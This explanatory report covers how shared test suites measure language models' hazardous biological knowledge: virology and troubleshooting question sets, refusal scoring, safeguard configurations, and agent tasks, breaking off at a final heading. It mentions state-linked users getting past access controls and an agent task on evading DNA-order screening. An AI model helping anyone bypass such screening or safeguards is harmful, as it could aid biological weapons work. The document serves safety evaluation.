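# Testing language models for hazardous biological knowledge: how shared test suites are built, used and kept current

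## Why language models are tested for hazardous biological knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, including a good deal of biology. They can explain a technique to a student, help a researcher work out why an experiment failed, or write the code for an analysis. Most of this is harmless or useful, but a small part is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate science and could also help someone cause harm. Since 2023, the companies that develop these models and some outside bodies have run evaluations to find out how much of this dual-use knowledge a model has and how readily it provides it. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or will do, with a stated scoring method. A test suite is a set of evaluations that testers run together on each new model.

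### The concern

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* points out that success in the practical sciences often depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. SecureBio is a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks and builds many of the tests in use. Because reading alone does not make someone good at laboratory work, the scarcity of tacit knowledge has been one of the barriers that keep people with bad intentions from making a working biological weapon. A model that helps anyone troubleshoot laboratory work, at any hour, might lower that barrier.

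OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), the safety report published with the model, describes two cases of concern. In the "High" case, a novice pursues a known pathogen, and the model supplies skills that used to take years of training. In the "Critical" case, an expert pursues a novel pathogen, and the model reduces trial and error in planning and design. OpenAI worries more about sustained help than about any single answer, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. This hypothesis explains why so many of the tests deal with troubleshooting and so few with plain facts.

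Public evidence of misuse is thin. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom think that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They also report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support such work. Anthropic saw the cases as significant dual-use research linked to state actors of concern, who routinely got past its access controls, but not as a sign of imminent attack. Neither expert opinion nor evidence of interest establishes how much a model would help, so developers have had to act without knowing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections as a precaution,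 because rising test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background.

### Every test measures a stand-in

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a language model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that would mean giving untrained people a model and asking them to try. They instead use proxies, measuring answers to written questions, performance on computer tasks, or how well volunteers do harmless laboratory work. Some of these proxies resemble the real threat more closely than others.

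OpenAI calls its tests of biological design "proxies". In one of them, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The protein is harmless, but OpenAI reasons that the same skill could carry over to dual-use design. In a test from the newer GPT-6.2 system card, the model worked through a simulated laboratory project on three benign organisms that stood in for hazardous ones (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

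Stand-in tests like this one are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. OpenAI notes that its protein task is more constrained than an open-ended design problem, and therefore takes a low score as a sign that dangerous capability is limited. A high score is much weaker evidence, since a model might manage the constrained task and still fail at the open-ended one. Similarly, someone who cannot answer written questions about laboratory work will probably not be much help in a laboratory, but being able to answer them doesn't show that they would be. When a test can no longer rule danger out, the developer cannot use it to determine whether the model is dangerous, as Anthropic's decision over Claude Opus 4 shows.

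The size of the gap between benchmark results and real-world risk is still disputed. Stephen Turner, a data scientist with some 15 years in and around biodefence, wrote a long review of the question, which he introduces in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The research group Epoch AI takes up the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

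### What a model can do and what it will do

A suite has to cover both a model's capability, which is what it could contribute if nothing held it back, and its safeguards, which determine what it will do for a user. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that OpenAI model outscored every model the group had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, it declined 66 percent of high-risk requests, while the best models decline more than 90 percent. It also answered 99 percent of the harmless requests. Any test of safeguards should also measure this, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to a biologist.

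*Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, classifies safeguards by where they act. Model-level safeguards train the model itself to refuse hazardous requests. System-level safeguards are separate filters or classifiers that block hazardous requests or answers without changing the model. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, which limits the model's capability rather than governing its use. Neither refusal training nor filtering is reliable alone. Refusal training doesn't remove what the model knows, and further training can undo the refusals. Filters miss some hazardous requests and block some legitimate science. The Forum argues for using both because imperfect safeguards protect better together if they fail for different reasons. OpenAI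 trains its models' refusals separately from its filters with that aim.

Because there are two layers, evaluators ask for the same model in several configurations.

| Configuration | Trained refusal | Filters | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | On | On | What help an ordinary user would get |
| Filters off | On | Off | How much the model holds back by itself |
| Helpful-only | Absent | Off | What the model is capable of |

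A helpful-only model, which SecureBio calls "railfree", is an unreleased version without biological safeguards. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to requesting such versions so that it can judge what a model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. It also commits to testing versions as close as possible to the one the public will use.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the middle row of the table is useful. In one test of hazardous requests, every production version of the model refused every time because of its filters. With the filters off, an early version of the same model refused 2.1 percent of the requests. Its trained layer was almost absent, but testing only the production version would have produced a perfect score. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused everything with the filters off. SecureBio thinks the trained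 layer matters because attackers might defeat the filters and a developer might switch them off for trusted customers.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure, because a model that declines a question scores nothing on it even if it knew the answer. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent, below the 80 percent that experts reach when their most common answer to each question counts. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the model's score rose to 90 percent, above the experts' score. Evaluators call this correction a refusal adjustment, and their methods differ. The two scores match 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the count, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86 percent, for the same answers. OpenAI's method gives an upper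 bound because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. Excluding those questions assumes that they were no harder than the rest.

### Kinds of test, and who runs them

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations, which sorts them by method and by domain. It lists three main methods:

- Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Testers can repeat them easily, usually score them by computer, and compare models on them.
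- In red-team exercises, experts play the part of an attacker and probe a model interactively, adapting to its answers as they go.
- Controlled studies compare people who have a model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. They measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it.

The domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge (what someone would need at particular steps of creating a threat) and automated processes, where the model carries out the work itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, is a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. Safeguard evaluations are tests from any domain that evaluators run with the model's protections in place. The Forum says most other evaluations take place after a developer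 has finished training a model's general behaviour and before it adds protections.

The Forum attached an admittedly incomplete list of 18 public documents that report or mention such tests. Twelve involve benchmarks, six involve red-teaming and six involve controlled studies, with some documents counted under two methods. Benchmarks are the most common method because they are easy to rerun, but they involve no human user, so they give only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone cause harm. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's recent work as an effort to get past "does the model know biology" and find out whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

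Half of the 18 documents came from the developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Most of the rest came from non-profits such as SecureBio, RAND and FutureHouse, or from academic researchers. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Bettelheim and Owens note that developers in the United States consult federal officials on biological risks voluntarily, and that calls for a formal government review are growing.

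These organizations borrow tests from one another. OpenAI's suite, for example, includes virology questions that SecureBio wrote. Borrowing is practical because each test is narrow. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's methods, Cai explains that the group designs each evaluation to measure one specific capability, then assembles a suite to cover the capabilities that a given kind of attack would need. If a different kind of attack becomes the bigger worry, evaluators can recombine the evaluations.

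### The life of a test

TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's suite, has been through nearly every stage that a test passes through.

To build the test, scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote down laboratory procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions on each of the 52 procedures, 156 in all, and other experts reviewed them. Using unpublished or altered procedures was meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed to test questions or answers before the test and inflates its score.

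Next, 12 outside scientists with doctorates took the test, and their scores served as an expert baseline. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at the group's 80th percentile, 36.4 percent. An indicative threshold is a score, chosen in advance, that counts as a warning sign but does not settle the decision alone. The threshold is rough because the 80th percentile in a group of 12 depends on the results of two or three people.

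OpenAI has since run the test on successive models. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent with refusals counted as correct, and either score clears the threshold. The system card also reports results from three related tests, two of which the model passed. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as "High" as a precaution, but added that laboratory studies with human participants could still change that conclusion.

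The last stage is retirement. OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering dropping it. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or inform a decision. Cai considers many biological evaluations pretty much saturated already.

### Why one test at launch is not enough

Testers have limited time to examine a model before its release. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. It had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, but received updated versions on 6 November, only eleven days before the public release. Its most important finding was the change in refusals between the early and updated versions, so results from the first week of testing would not have accurately described the released model.

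Developers adjust the filters around a model after launch without renaming it. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the refusal rates of released models both rose and fell within three months, so a safeguard score needs to include the date of the test.

Evaluators repeat capability tests mainly because new models come out, and the difficulty is keeping the comparison between models fair. SecureBio maintains a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. It runs each test in the same configuration for every model, so that a higher score reflects a change in the model rather than in the test setup. The group can also use these results to see when scores on a test have stopped being informative and it needs a harder one.

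## Question sets scored against human experts

A model's score on a set of written questions means little by itself, because 50% could be a poor result or a remarkable one depending on how hard the questions are. Evaluators therefore also give the questions to human specialists and report their scores.

### Early public sets

Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in 2024. It has sections on biology and chemistry and mainly tests the theory behind hazardous uses. Models soon did well on it. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent, against an expert baseline of 60 percent.

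LAB-Bench, from the non-profit FutureHouse, is closer to a biologist's daily work. One part, ProtocolQA, covers laboratory procedures, and others cover DNA cloning and biological sequences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench among the tests that developers reported for their models in spring 2025. By then the best models matched specialists on much of this material. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight benchmarks, including parts of WMDP and LAB-Bench, and finds that models had overtaken the human experts on several of the hardest.

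SecureBio thought that exam-style questions missed a major part of laboratory work. Researchers often have to interpret an ambiguous result, frequently an image, and decide what to try next. The group wanted to test that skill, and chose virology because the field matters most to its work on preventing pandemics.

### How specialists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, in April 2025. To write it, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience; the average was just under six. Many joined after meeting the team at the American Society for Virology's annual conference, since the project was hard to explain in a cold email. The 68 specialists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes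 an experimental situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

Other experts then reviewed and edited every question, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. Finally, people without the expertise tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio discarded any they got right. This process removed more than a third of the submissions and left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

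The web-search check makes the test harder and a good score more informative. A model that gives an answer a layperson could find with a search engine adds little to what that person can already do.

SecureBio deliberately left general methods of molecular and cell biology out of the VCT so that the score would reflect virology in particular. It also excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them, all standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio states that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. It argues that a model able to troubleshoot these methods could give equally good advice on the more worrying ones. That is plausible, but the VCT cannot confirm it because the test omits the most worrying material.

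### Scoring and the expert baseline

A model can take the VCT with open-ended answers or with answer options. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes SecureBio's preferred format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, and it gets no partial credit.

This rule makes low scores normal. Someone who marked statements at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Even a virologist who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time would get a six-statement question right only about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶), assuming the judgements are independent.

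Human virologists averaged 22.1 percent. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that SecureBio gave each of the 36 experts in the baseline a subset of questions matched to their declared specialties and let them use the internet. The low average therefore means that a single specialist seldom identifies every statement that other specialists agreed on, not that the experts knew little about their own fields. The chart in SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. The report refers to median baselines, which probably explains the difference.

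OpenAI wanted to set a warning level for its own decisions at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. SecureBio had reported that the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent, so OpenAI rounded this to 31 percent and made it the indicative threshold.

A threshold of this kind compares a model's score on all 322 questions with people's scores on much smaller subsets, which can change the model's apparent rank. In SecureBio's first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent on the whole test, which would clear OpenAI's threshold. But when SecureBio compared it with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, the model ranked only at the 75th percentile. This second comparison is fairer because both sides answer the same questions.

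Scores also depend on the question format. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro used a version of the VCT in which the model chooses a single answer. Guessing is much easier in that version, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from other versions.

### VCT scores since 2024

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist, but nobody knew this at the time because the test did not yet exist. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* argues for more rigorous testing before launch, on the grounds that models had been available to the public for many months before anyone could confirm that they outscored experts.

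Later scores from SecureBio's own runs, all in the multiple-answer format, were as follows.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

When SecureBio published the test, o3 had the highest score and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists on their own questions. A year later, GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other leading model SecureBio had seen do so. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of SecureBio's chart with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

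Because an answer gets credit only if every statement is judged correctly, these percentages exaggerate the difference in underlying accuracy. With six independent statements per question, as in the example above, a score of 22 percent corresponds to judging about 78 percent of statements correctly, and a score of 61 percent to about 92 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the real questions vary in length and their statements are probably not independent. The improvement is large on any reading, but a score nearly three times as high does not mean that models know three times as much as virologists.

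Small differences between models' scores need careful interpretation. SecureBio runs the test at least ten times on each model and reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3. That margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The standard error from using these 322 questions, rather than another 322 from the same writers, could alone be as large as 2.8 percentage points. The three-point rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may well be real on these questions, but it is weak evidence of a general advance in virology.

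Exploiting patterns in the answer options probably accounts for little of the lead held by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models score almost the same on the original test as on the newer VCT-v2, which makes such shortcuts harder.

SecureBio offers another explanation for the models' lead over experts. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem. A model trained on papers, patents and online forum posts by many specialists may be good at reproducing the field's consensus, whereas an individual virologist knows a narrower range of cases and sometimes departs from that consensus. SecureBio also points out that the lead did not depend on the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, because older models had already matched or beaten the virologists.

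### Molecular biology, human pathogens and rare expertise

The VCT omits general laboratory methods and the most hazardous virology. SecureBio has built further question sets that cover some of this material, and described them in its report on GPT-5.5.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) follows the design of the VCT but has no images. It covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent and outperformed every expert who took it.

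The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has the same text-only design. Its questions cover practical work on a few groups of human pathogens that an expert panel identified as especially worrying if misused, which makes it more relevant to the threat than the VCT. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 percent, higher than its VCT score, and again outperformed all the experts. Because the two tests use different questions, the scores don't show that the model knows more about dangerous pathogens than about virology in general. They give some support to SecureBio's argument that skill at ordinary troubleshooting carries over to the more worrying cases.

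World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of leading specialists have, such as how to reason from one species to another or design a difficult experiment. The model writes free-form answers, and a marking scheme lists the points each answer must contain and the points it must not. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, lower than several earlier OpenAI models.

On WCB, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Experts often take only part of a test because their time is expensive and few can answer questions across the whole field. An expert's score on two questions can be higher than that of a model that answered all 96, or far below the expert's real ability. A group's average is steadier than any individual's rank, so a claim that a model "beats 94 percent of experts" is less certain than the figure suggests.

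Progress on these sets has been less regular than on the VCT. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 66.5 percent on HPCT and 67.6 percent on WCB. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then reached a new high on the VCT but fell to 65.9 percent on HPCT and 61.6 percent on WCB. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on the VCT and slightly higher on HPCT, but lower on MBCT and WCB. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up in biology.

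Across these releases, scores improved steadily on the VCT but declined on WCB after GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer that ran only one of the tests would have missed the difference. SecureBio's public dashboard also combines results into a single Bio Capabilities Index, using a method that Epoch AI developed for general capabilities. An index reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, but it also hides cases where a model improves in one part of biology while getting worse in another.

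### Published procedures and unpublished ones

OpenAI uses the VCT alongside three question sets of its own, all on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting, to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice. The scores below are GPT-6 Astra's from September 2026, before any correction for refusals.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses 108 questions from FutureHouse's ProtocolQA. Each takes a common published procedure, introduces a serious error, describes the result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the original answer options, so the model has to diagnose the fault without a list of possibilities, as it would if a real user asked for help. For the baseline, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. Their 80th-percentile score, 54 percent, is the indicative threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36 percent. This was the only one of the four sets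 on which it stayed below the threshold even after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

OpenAI wrote the second set with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some ask about tacit knowledge that a person could get only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a particular paper's authors. Others ask about problems whose solutions only people who have tried the procedure would know. OpenAI has never published the set, so the questions should not be in models' training data. The threshold is 80 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent.

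The 80 percent threshold is the experts' consensus score, not the 80th percentile. Pooling their answers cancels out many individual mistakes, so it is normally harder to beat than a good individual's score. OpenAI's other thresholds all represent one strong expert working alone.

TroubleshootingBench, described in the opening section, covers procedures that are not available online and, like ProtocolQA Open-Ended, requires short written answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44 percent, above the 36.4 percent threshold.

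The model beat strong experts on private procedures but lost to them on well-known ones, which is surprising for a model trained on published text. This may be partly because the experts found ProtocolQA much easier, perhaps because its errors are more obvious than those in TroubleshootingBench. Its threshold is therefore almost 18 points higher, while the model's scores on the two sets differ by only seven points. Whether a model passes such a test depends as much on how well the experts did as on what the model knows.

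OpenAI suspects that the 60-question set, like TroubleshootingBench, is close to saturation, and may retire it too. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench at the end of October 2026, in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety report for a life sciences model.

### How to count a refused question

All of these scores depend on what the evaluator does when a model declines to answer. Let n be the number of questions, c the number that the model answered correctly and r the number it refused. Evaluators use three formulas:

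- **c/n** treats a refusal as a wrong answer. It describes how much correct help the model gave in the test.
- **c/(n − r)** removes refused questions from the count. SecureBio reports this figure.
- **(c + r)/n** treats a refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI reports this figure beside the uncorrected score, as a cautious upper bound.

Whether GPT-6 Astra passes the 80 percent threshold on the 60-question set depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's published percentages fit 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting refusals as wrong gives 38/60 (63.33 percent), which is below the threshold. Excluding them gives 38/44 (about 86 percent), and counting them as correct gives 54/60 (90 percent), both of which are above it.

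The counts are inferred from the percentages, assuming that OpenAI ran the test only once, which it may not have done. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, for example, 41.36 percent of 108 questions is 44.67 correct answers, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs or awarded partial credit. If the 60-question scores are also averages, 38 and 16 are the average counts per run.

An evaluator needs to know q, the share of refused questions the model could have answered correctly. If the model answered c of n questions correctly and refused r, its true score is (c + qr)/n. Counting refusals as wrong sets q to zero, and counting them as right sets it to one. Leaving refused questions out sets q to the model's success rate on the questions it did answer, here 38 out of 44.

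The model needs 48 correct answers to reach 80 percent on this test, ten more than it gave. It would have passed if it knew the answers to at least ten of the 16 questions it refused. Guessing among the four options would yield about four more correct answers, for a total score of 70 percent. Given the model's record on the other questions, it seems likely that it knew at least ten of the 16, unless the refused questions were much harder. They were presumably more hazardous, but that doesn't necessarily make them more difficult.

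The same arithmetic works for all four sets in OpenAI's suite. The figures in the table that exclude refusals were calculated from the two percentages OpenAI published for each set.

| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
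| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The 60-question set is the only one where the formula determines whether the model passes. In SecureBio's own run of the VCT, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 percent with refusals excluded, about two points below the figure calculated from OpenAI's results. Two organizations can get slightly different scores for the same model even when they treat refusals the same way, because they may test different versions or use different settings.

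Each formula becomes unreliable when a model refuses many questions. A model that refused every question would score zero under the first formula and 100 percent under the third, while the second would require dividing by zero. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of HPCT and more than half of MBCT, and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the remaining questions. Its apparent lead on HPCT is based on less than a tenth of the test, and nobody can tell whether those questions were typical. SecureBio fades a model's point on its charts when refusals exceed 25 percent and adds a warning sign above 90 percent.

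Refusals can also distort comparisons over time. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra refused far more often than earlier models on some of its tests, which sharply raised the adjusted scores. The company attributes most of that increase to its safety training, not greater knowledge. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores could mistake the additional refusals for greater capability.

Deciding what counts as a refusal is also complicated. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 longer computer tasks, the model sometimes refused but then supplied part of the solution. An evaluator who discards every response containing a refusal would miss these partial solutions.

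A helpful-only model avoids most of these problems because it seldom refuses. OpenAI used one to test whether a model could help an expert create a novel threat. But SecureBio's question-set scores for GPT-6 Astra came from a version that kept its trained refusals, so they involve an assumption about the questions it declined.

### What a score above the experts means

GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the VCT means that, given a clear written account of a laboratory problem, the model identifies the answer that experienced virologists agree on far more reliably than a single virologist usually does. A student with a failed experiment could get advice comparable to a senior colleague's at any time of day.

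The score does not show that the student's next experiment would work. In a laboratory, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and carry out the advice by hand. In the VCT, a specialist has already chosen the details, and nobody has to carry out the advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, raises a similar concern about tests that use images from scientific papers. Everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting observations, which may be less common in material selected for publication. OpenAI responded with BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data.

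Another objection is that a novice could not ask such detailed questions in the first place. SecureBio accepts that this is partly true, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can take beginners to the point where they get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. The reply is reasonable, but the VCT can't test it because specialists wrote every question in technical language. Only trials of novices working with a model can show how many of them get that far.

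After virologists had finished SecureBio's test, the group asked some of them whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all of them said they did not use language models in their work. That was in 2025, and habits have probably changed since, but it shows that a model could outscore specialists for a year without much effect on how they worked.

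Models also look stronger against individual experts than they would against a laboratory. A virologist with a puzzling result usually asks several colleagues, each of whom knows a different variation of the technique. In the baseline, each expert could use the internet but worked alone, while several experts had agreed on the answer key. A team of virologists who discussed each question would presumably score well above 22 percent. This matters less for the threat that worries OpenAI most, a novice who would otherwise have no expert help.

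Answer keys become harder to trust as models' scores rise. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it was unclear how to score them. When experts clearly outperformed models, evaluators could safely treat such disagreements as the models' mistakes. Once models outscore every individual expert, some disagreements may come from errors in the key, and asking another expert may not resolve them.

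## Tasks done by AI agents and predictions of unpublished experiments

A question set can test whether a model gives good advice for a person to carry out, but language models now do some of the work themselves. Given software tools, a model can write code, run it, check the output and correct its mistakes without a person directing each step. Evaluators call such a system an agent. Some parts of biological research, such as designing a DNA sequence or analysing data, take place entirely on a computer, so an agent can do them from start to finish and a tester can check the result.

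Specialist biological software normally takes deep expertise to use well. RAND warns that agents may lower this barrier for people who want to design a weapon, and notes that few benchmarks test whether agents can choose and run such software for sophisticated design work.

### ABC-Bench

SecureBio built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark to test agents on practical molecular biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results from it in their system cards. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, describe its three tasks:

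- In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that join into a longer sequence, which is routine work in molecular biology.
- Screening Evasion concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on their customers' orders. Liu and colleagues keep the prompt out of their paper.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes a program that makes a low-cost laboratory robot assemble DNA by a standard technique.

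A program checks the agent's output against fixed criteria and gives partial credit for each one it meets. Whether DNA fragments join into the target sequence doesn't depend on expert judgment, so this scoring avoids a weakness of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose answer key relies on agreement among a few specialists.

For the expert baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and were not allowed to use AI. They spent 175 hours in total. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task ten times. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and exclude refusals.

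| Task | Experts | Experts' average | Models' scores | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. This conclusion is too strong for Screening Evasion, because half of the models have no score to compare: three refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90 percent. Refusals also affected Fragment Design, where Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score but refused more than half of the attempts.

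The median expert was also very easy to beat. In Fragment Design, a model score of 0.75 ranked at the 58th percentile of the 12 experts, while scores of 0.76 and 1 both ranked at the 92nd. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one must have scored 1. Those five scores add up to about 4, which accounts for the 12 experts' average of 0.33, so the other seven, including the median expert, must have scored zero or very close to it. The percentiles for Screening Evasion imply a similar pattern, with seven of the 13 experts averaging below 0.05.

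Liu and colleagues suggest that the format held back the seven qualified biologists who appeared unable to do a routine part of their own job. This is more plausible than a lack of skill. The experts had to write code, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and several submissions contained programming errors. Liu and colleagues recommend letting future participants use their usual tools. For now, comparisons with the best experts are more informative than comparisons with the median. On the robot task, six of the eight models outscored all nine experts.

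An experiment in a real laboratory also gives the robot task some support. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model at the time, wrote programs for a robot to assemble harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant photographed the robot's deck, told the model where the materials were, and passed back error messages until the program ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model had been less successful in simulation, perhaps because it did not always check its work there. Someone who does little more than return error messages may therefore get more from an agent than its benchmark score suggests.

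Models did worst on Screening Evasion, for which no published procedure exists. SecureBio now uses a harder version, on which the latest models have made no clear progress. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 and 72.8 percent, and SecureBio later gave GPT-6.2 Astra 69.8 percent. One answer from GPT-6 Astra was the first to earn full credit, but SecureBio's experts had concerns about its efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice. Automatic scoring is consistent, but it cannot resolve these concerns.

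### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Many biologists who design proteins or study genomes use biological AI models, which learn mainly from sequences and structures instead of ordinary text. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to treat these models and language models as separate risks. They expected language models to make dual-use knowledge accessible to novices and biological models to extend what experts could do. Coding agents weaken this division because they could help someone build a harmful biological model or modify an existing one to get round its safeguards.

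SecureBio's ReproBAIT measures part of this ability. An agent receives the scientific papers that describe a biological AI tool and has to reproduce the tool independently. Testers compare the copy's performance with the published figure, so a score of 100 percent means the copy works as well as the original.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69 percent of published performance across six tasks, and the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83 percent on the same six. SecureBio reports that the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9 and 106.6 percent, depending on the task, so it exceeded published performance on at least one task.

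A range of scores is hard to compare with an average, but it limits what the average could be. If SecureBio used the same six tasks, the lowest possible average is 82.7 percent, with five scores at the bottom of the range and one at the top. The highest possible average is 101.8 percent. At worst, GPT-6.2 Astra therefore did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and it may have done much better.

Rebuilding a tool is easier than inventing one, because the papers describe the design and show that a solution exists. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a crude method already reached 60 percent of published performance on a task, 69 percent would be unimpressive.

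SecureBio has also tested models on open-ended work. OpenAI reports that the two versions of GPT-6 Astra were the first models to produce usable protein designs within the time and computing limits of a SecureBio design task. ABLE is another evaluation in which agents do biological work on a computer.

### Predicting results that nobody has published

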